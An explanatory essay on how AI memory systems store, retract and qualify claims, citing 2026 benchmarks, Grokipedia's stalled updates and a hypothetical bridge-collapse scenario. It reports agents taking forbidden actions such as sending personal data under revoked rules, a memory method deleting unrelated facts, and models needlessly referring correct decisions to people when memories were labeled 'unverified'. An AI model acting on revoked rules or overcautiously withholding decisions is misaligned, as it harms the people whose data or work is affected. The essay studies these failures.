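
*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared a memory that kept every version of a fact with one that kept only the latest, using Wikidata facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated fact first 53% of the time, because the old and new notes name the same subject. Murshed then used a better search that ranked the same statement first in both memories. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reading the top five results, answered 98.3% of questions correctly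 from the memory with only the latest versions, but 32.7% from the one with every version. When each note showed its year, the model scored 98.3% with both. Keeping old claims is therefore fairly safe, as long as the model can see their dates.

Graphiti stored dates for its facts and correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated ones as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use those marks. When Murshed put the valid facts first, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

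Overwriting can go wrong too. Murshed also tested ERASE, a method in which a language model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts most similar to a new one. With the Qwen model making the decisions, it deleted some facts about people and organizations that the new information hadn't mentioned. For 13% of the facts tested, no version appeared in the search results.

Ignoring a withdrawal can be dangerous when the stored claim is a rule. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems by storing an organization's old rule that allowed an action, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and a new rule that forbade it. In the main test, two systems returned the revoked rule and ranked it above its replacement every time, though one of them, Mem0, did so only with its usual filter turned off. Agents using nine models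 then took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. A filter that removed revoked rules before they reached the model brought the rate to zero. Telling the model to disregard outdated rules only reduced it to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which rule was outdated.

A filter can only remove claims that have been marked as outdated. When five systems had to detect a rule change from ordinary text, Zep recorded the change in six of nine cases, Graphiti in four, and the other three in none.

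Many changes are harder to spot because nobody states them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. An assistant should then stop suggesting bicycle routes, although the user never withdrew the earlier remark. The benchmark contains 400 such cases, each with a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that wrongly assumes it does, and a neutral request whose answer should reflect the change.

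The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right. When the two remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, it identified the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but when a request assumed the old fact, it corrected the assumption only 30% of the time. Most of the memory products scored below 10%. Chao and colleagues ran them all with GPT-4o mini, which scored 8.7% on its own, so these low scores partly reflect a weak model. Newer models may well do better.

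The product LightMem shows that finding the new information isn't enough. It retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the direct questions and false-premise requests. But when storing new remarks, it marked only 3.3% of the conflicting old entries it compared them with for an update. Chao and colleagues then built CUPMem, a prototype that identifies outdated memories as soon as new information arrives. This raised GPT-4o mini's score to 68%. CUPMem was much better than Gemini at rejecting false assumptions, but worse at applying the change to neutral requests.

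Memory products can also lose the doubt attached to a claim. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that Mem0 and LangMem turned a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into a flat statement that Alice had administrator access. A later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), compared two ways of preserving such doubts when a model has to shorten its notes drastically. Putting the source, certainty and date in labeled fields worked better than putting them in brackets. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the claim's status survived 30% of the time in labeled fields and 14% in brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. These are still poor results for a record that other answers depend on. It would be safer to have ordinary software copy the fields unchanged and let the model shorten only the text.

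### Grokipedia's frozen pages

Grokipedia is much larger, with about 5.9 million pages. According to Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026), it starts from copies of Wikipedia articles, and xAI's model Grok adds material to them. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok reviews. In 2025 Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that Grokipedia was much more likely than Wikipedia to cite websites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, finds many errors but credits it with turning up details from obscure parts of the internet that Wikipedia could learn from.

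In April 2026 Grokipedia stopped processing changes without announcing it. Lawfare, a website about law and security, tested it that summer by suggesting an uncontroversial fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June. As Techdirt recounts, other users had already suggested it, and some of their requests had been "in review" since the day after the sale. By August about 13,000 edits were waiting, while people and AI services kept using the pages, according to *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась* (Antipov, 2026). *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (CHIP Online, 2026) reports that Grok had begun rechecking articles and processing suggestions again by the end of September.

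An AI system that read Grokipedia's SpaceX page in August would have found no mention of the sale. That omission would have been some evidence that no sale had happened if the page had been regularly reviewed, but it was not. A system that relies on a reference work therefore needs a record of when someone last reviewed each page, because the download date does not show this.

### One false report over 72 hours

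Suppose a river floods, and a local site reports that the road bridge has collapsed when only a footbridge beside it has fallen. Within a few hours three other sites copy the story, and by hour 12 the police have closed the road to inspect the bridge. At hour 30 the local site retracts its report and explains that its reporter mixed up the two bridges. At hour 60 the police reopen the road.

Two travel systems follow these events. One keeps a single note about the bridge and overwrites it with the latest news. The other gives each claim its own record. An hour after the report, its record of the collapse looks like this:

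| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The road bridge has collapsed |
| Status | Provisional |
| Source | One local site, which doesn't explain how it knows |
| Entered | Hour 0 |
| Used by | Bus guide: take the northern detour |
| Review | Hour 3, and again after any new report |

Both systems have also told bus drivers to take the northern detour. This is how each might answer someone who asks about the bridge:

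| Time | System that overwrites | System that keeps records |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The bridge has collapsed. | One local site reports that the bridge has collapsed. Nobody has confirmed it, but use another route if you can. |
| Hour 12 | The bridge has collapsed and the road is closed. | Police have closed the road for an inspection. Four sites report a collapse, but three of them copied the first. |
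| Hour 31 | The bridge is standing. | The bridge is standing, and the site has withdrawn its report. The road is still closed for inspection. |
| Hour 72 | The bridge is standing. | The bridge is open, and buses are using it again. |

At hour 31 the overwriting system gives a true answer that sends drivers to a closed road, because the new note replaced the one about the closure. Its bus guide isn't connected to the bridge, so at hour 72 buses are still taking a detour they no longer need.

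In the other system, the detour was based on the reported collapse and, from hour 12, also on the closure. The retraction removed only the first reason, so the detour rightly stayed. The closure record had its own review date, which led the system to check again and find that the road had reopened. The system could also show a driver why it had mentioned a collapse on the first night, while the overwriting system no longer has any record of this.

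Overwriting does have advantages. It uses fewer resources and leaves no old version that the model could use in place of the current one. If the bridge really had collapsed, the overwriting system's first answer would have been right and easier to act on. A more careful overwriting system could have stored "one site reports a collapse" at hour 1, but that wouldn't have solved the later problems.

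### Which parts have researchers tested?

Researchers have tested most parts of the second design separately.

| Part | Evidence | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping old versions with dates | Murshed: as accurate as keeping only the latest, if the model sees the dates | Retractions, which the test left out |
| Hiding withdrawn claims from the model | Shen and colleagues: no forbidden actions in 1,620 trials | News reports, since the test used an organization's rules |
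| Links between claims | Wang and colleagues: 0.3% unsafe publications instead of 62% | News stories, which seldom state what they rest on |
| Labeled source and certainty | Kwon: status survives shortening more often | Whether answers about news improve |
| Review dates | Only methods for predicting which facts have expired | Whether scheduled checks catch errors sooner |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, came closest to testing the whole design. Their system keeps superseded memories, follows links to whatever depended on them, and labels each memory as active, in need of verification, superseded or only of historical use. It answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. On the questions about the past, it scored 100%, compared with 42% for a system that rewrote memories in place.

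The test gave weaker evidence for following links to trace consequences than for keeping history. Without link-following, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also supplied the links themselves, and every case had the same simple chain of three memories, so the test doesn't show how well the design would work on a breaking story.

Review dates have the least evidence behind them, but provenance alone can't replace them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) explains that a link from a memory to its source stays correct even after a newer document replaces the source, so a system finds the correction only if it looks for it. The paper studies agents that can check only some of their memories, as will be the case for any large system. Such a system has to choose which memories to check, and the harm that an error could do seems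 a better guide than the age of the claim.

### Can caution cost lives?

A system can issue a warning based on a claim it still marks as provisional, as the record-keeping system did when it warned drivers in the first hour. Delayed acceptance therefore doesn't have to hold back flood and fire warnings, which people need before anyone has confirmed them.

A hedge can still affect a model more strongly than its author intended. In the access test in Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence*, a note contained the false claim that Alice was an administrator, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 81% of the requests. With "probably" in the note, it granted none. Refusing was right because the claim was false, but a system that reacted the same way to "the dam has probably failed" might not warn anyone.

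Kwon also tested how caution affects decisions when a memory is correct. When the memory was a flat statement, five models made the right decision every time. When it was labeled "unverified", they needlessly referred up to 74% of the decisions to a person, depending on the model. When told not to trust the memory, all five referred every decision. A reliable directory to check against solved the problem in the three models tested with one, but there may be no such directory in the first hour of a flood. Developers should therefore decide in advance what the system does with an unconfirmed warning, so that the response doesn't depend on how a model reacts to a word like "probably".

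Strict checking can also throw away good information. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined stored memories whose citations didn't fully support them. For nearly 60% of these, the support was elsewhere in the conversation history. A system that deleted every memory with an inadequate citation would have deleted these supported memories too.

The extra storage and computation are easier to measure, and they look acceptable for important claims. Keeping every version roughly doubled the number of entries in Murshed's main test. Over 100 updates and 300 questions, PACMI made 400 extra model calls, compared with 100 for the methods with the next highest number. Most of PACMI's extra calls checked every question for outdated assumptions, and a system could reduce them by running this check only when its search turns up a claim that is no longer active.

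### Established institutions and surprising findings

Caution may also favor sources that are already trusted. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on social media, in a message labeled "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. Many aerosol scientists disagreed, and in July 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognize the risk. The organization later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A system that judged claims by the standing of their source would have stored the denial as settled and treated the correct view as a fringe opinion. Language models' preference for government sources could easily lead a system to make this kind of error.

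The best reply is to judge a claim by the checks it has passed, regardless of who made it, and to judge denials the same way. In March 2020, the claim that COVID-19 was not airborne had not yet survived serious attempts to refute it, so both that claim and its opposite should have been provisional. Under this standard, surprising claims can be accepted quickly, as the theorem about matrix multiplication was after a proof checker verified it.

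This reply is only partly convincing, because few subjects have anything like a proof checker. In medicine the decisive check may be a large trial, and established institutions run most of those. An unusual claim could stay provisional for years because nobody who could fund a trial wants to test it. Keeping the claim visible with its evidence and a review date is better than discarding it, but doesn't get it tested.

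Developers could at least measure the size of the problem by tracking how many provisional claims later turned out to be true and how long the system took to accept them, with separate figures for claims from large institutions and from everyone else. None of the memory experiments described here measured this.

### When a claim reaches the weights

All of these methods depend on a record outside the model. Once a developer has trained a model on a claim, the model can repeat it without its source, date or status, and editing the weights to correct it is unreliable. To keep claims linked to their sources, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues in 2024 trained a small model on invented biographies to name the document that an answer came from. This is much harder for a fact that appears on thousands of web pages, many of them copies.

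For now, it is more practical to leave provisional claims out of the training data where possible, and to keep facts that change in a store the model consults. Developers should also log which documents went into each model's training data, so that after a major retraction they know which models to test. These measures won't catch every error, because a false story may have spread across the web before anyone collected the pages.

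If a claim on a website is already in a model, the model may have learned it from that same website. Without a record of where the model's knowledge came from, a system shouldn't count the model's agreement as independent confirmation.
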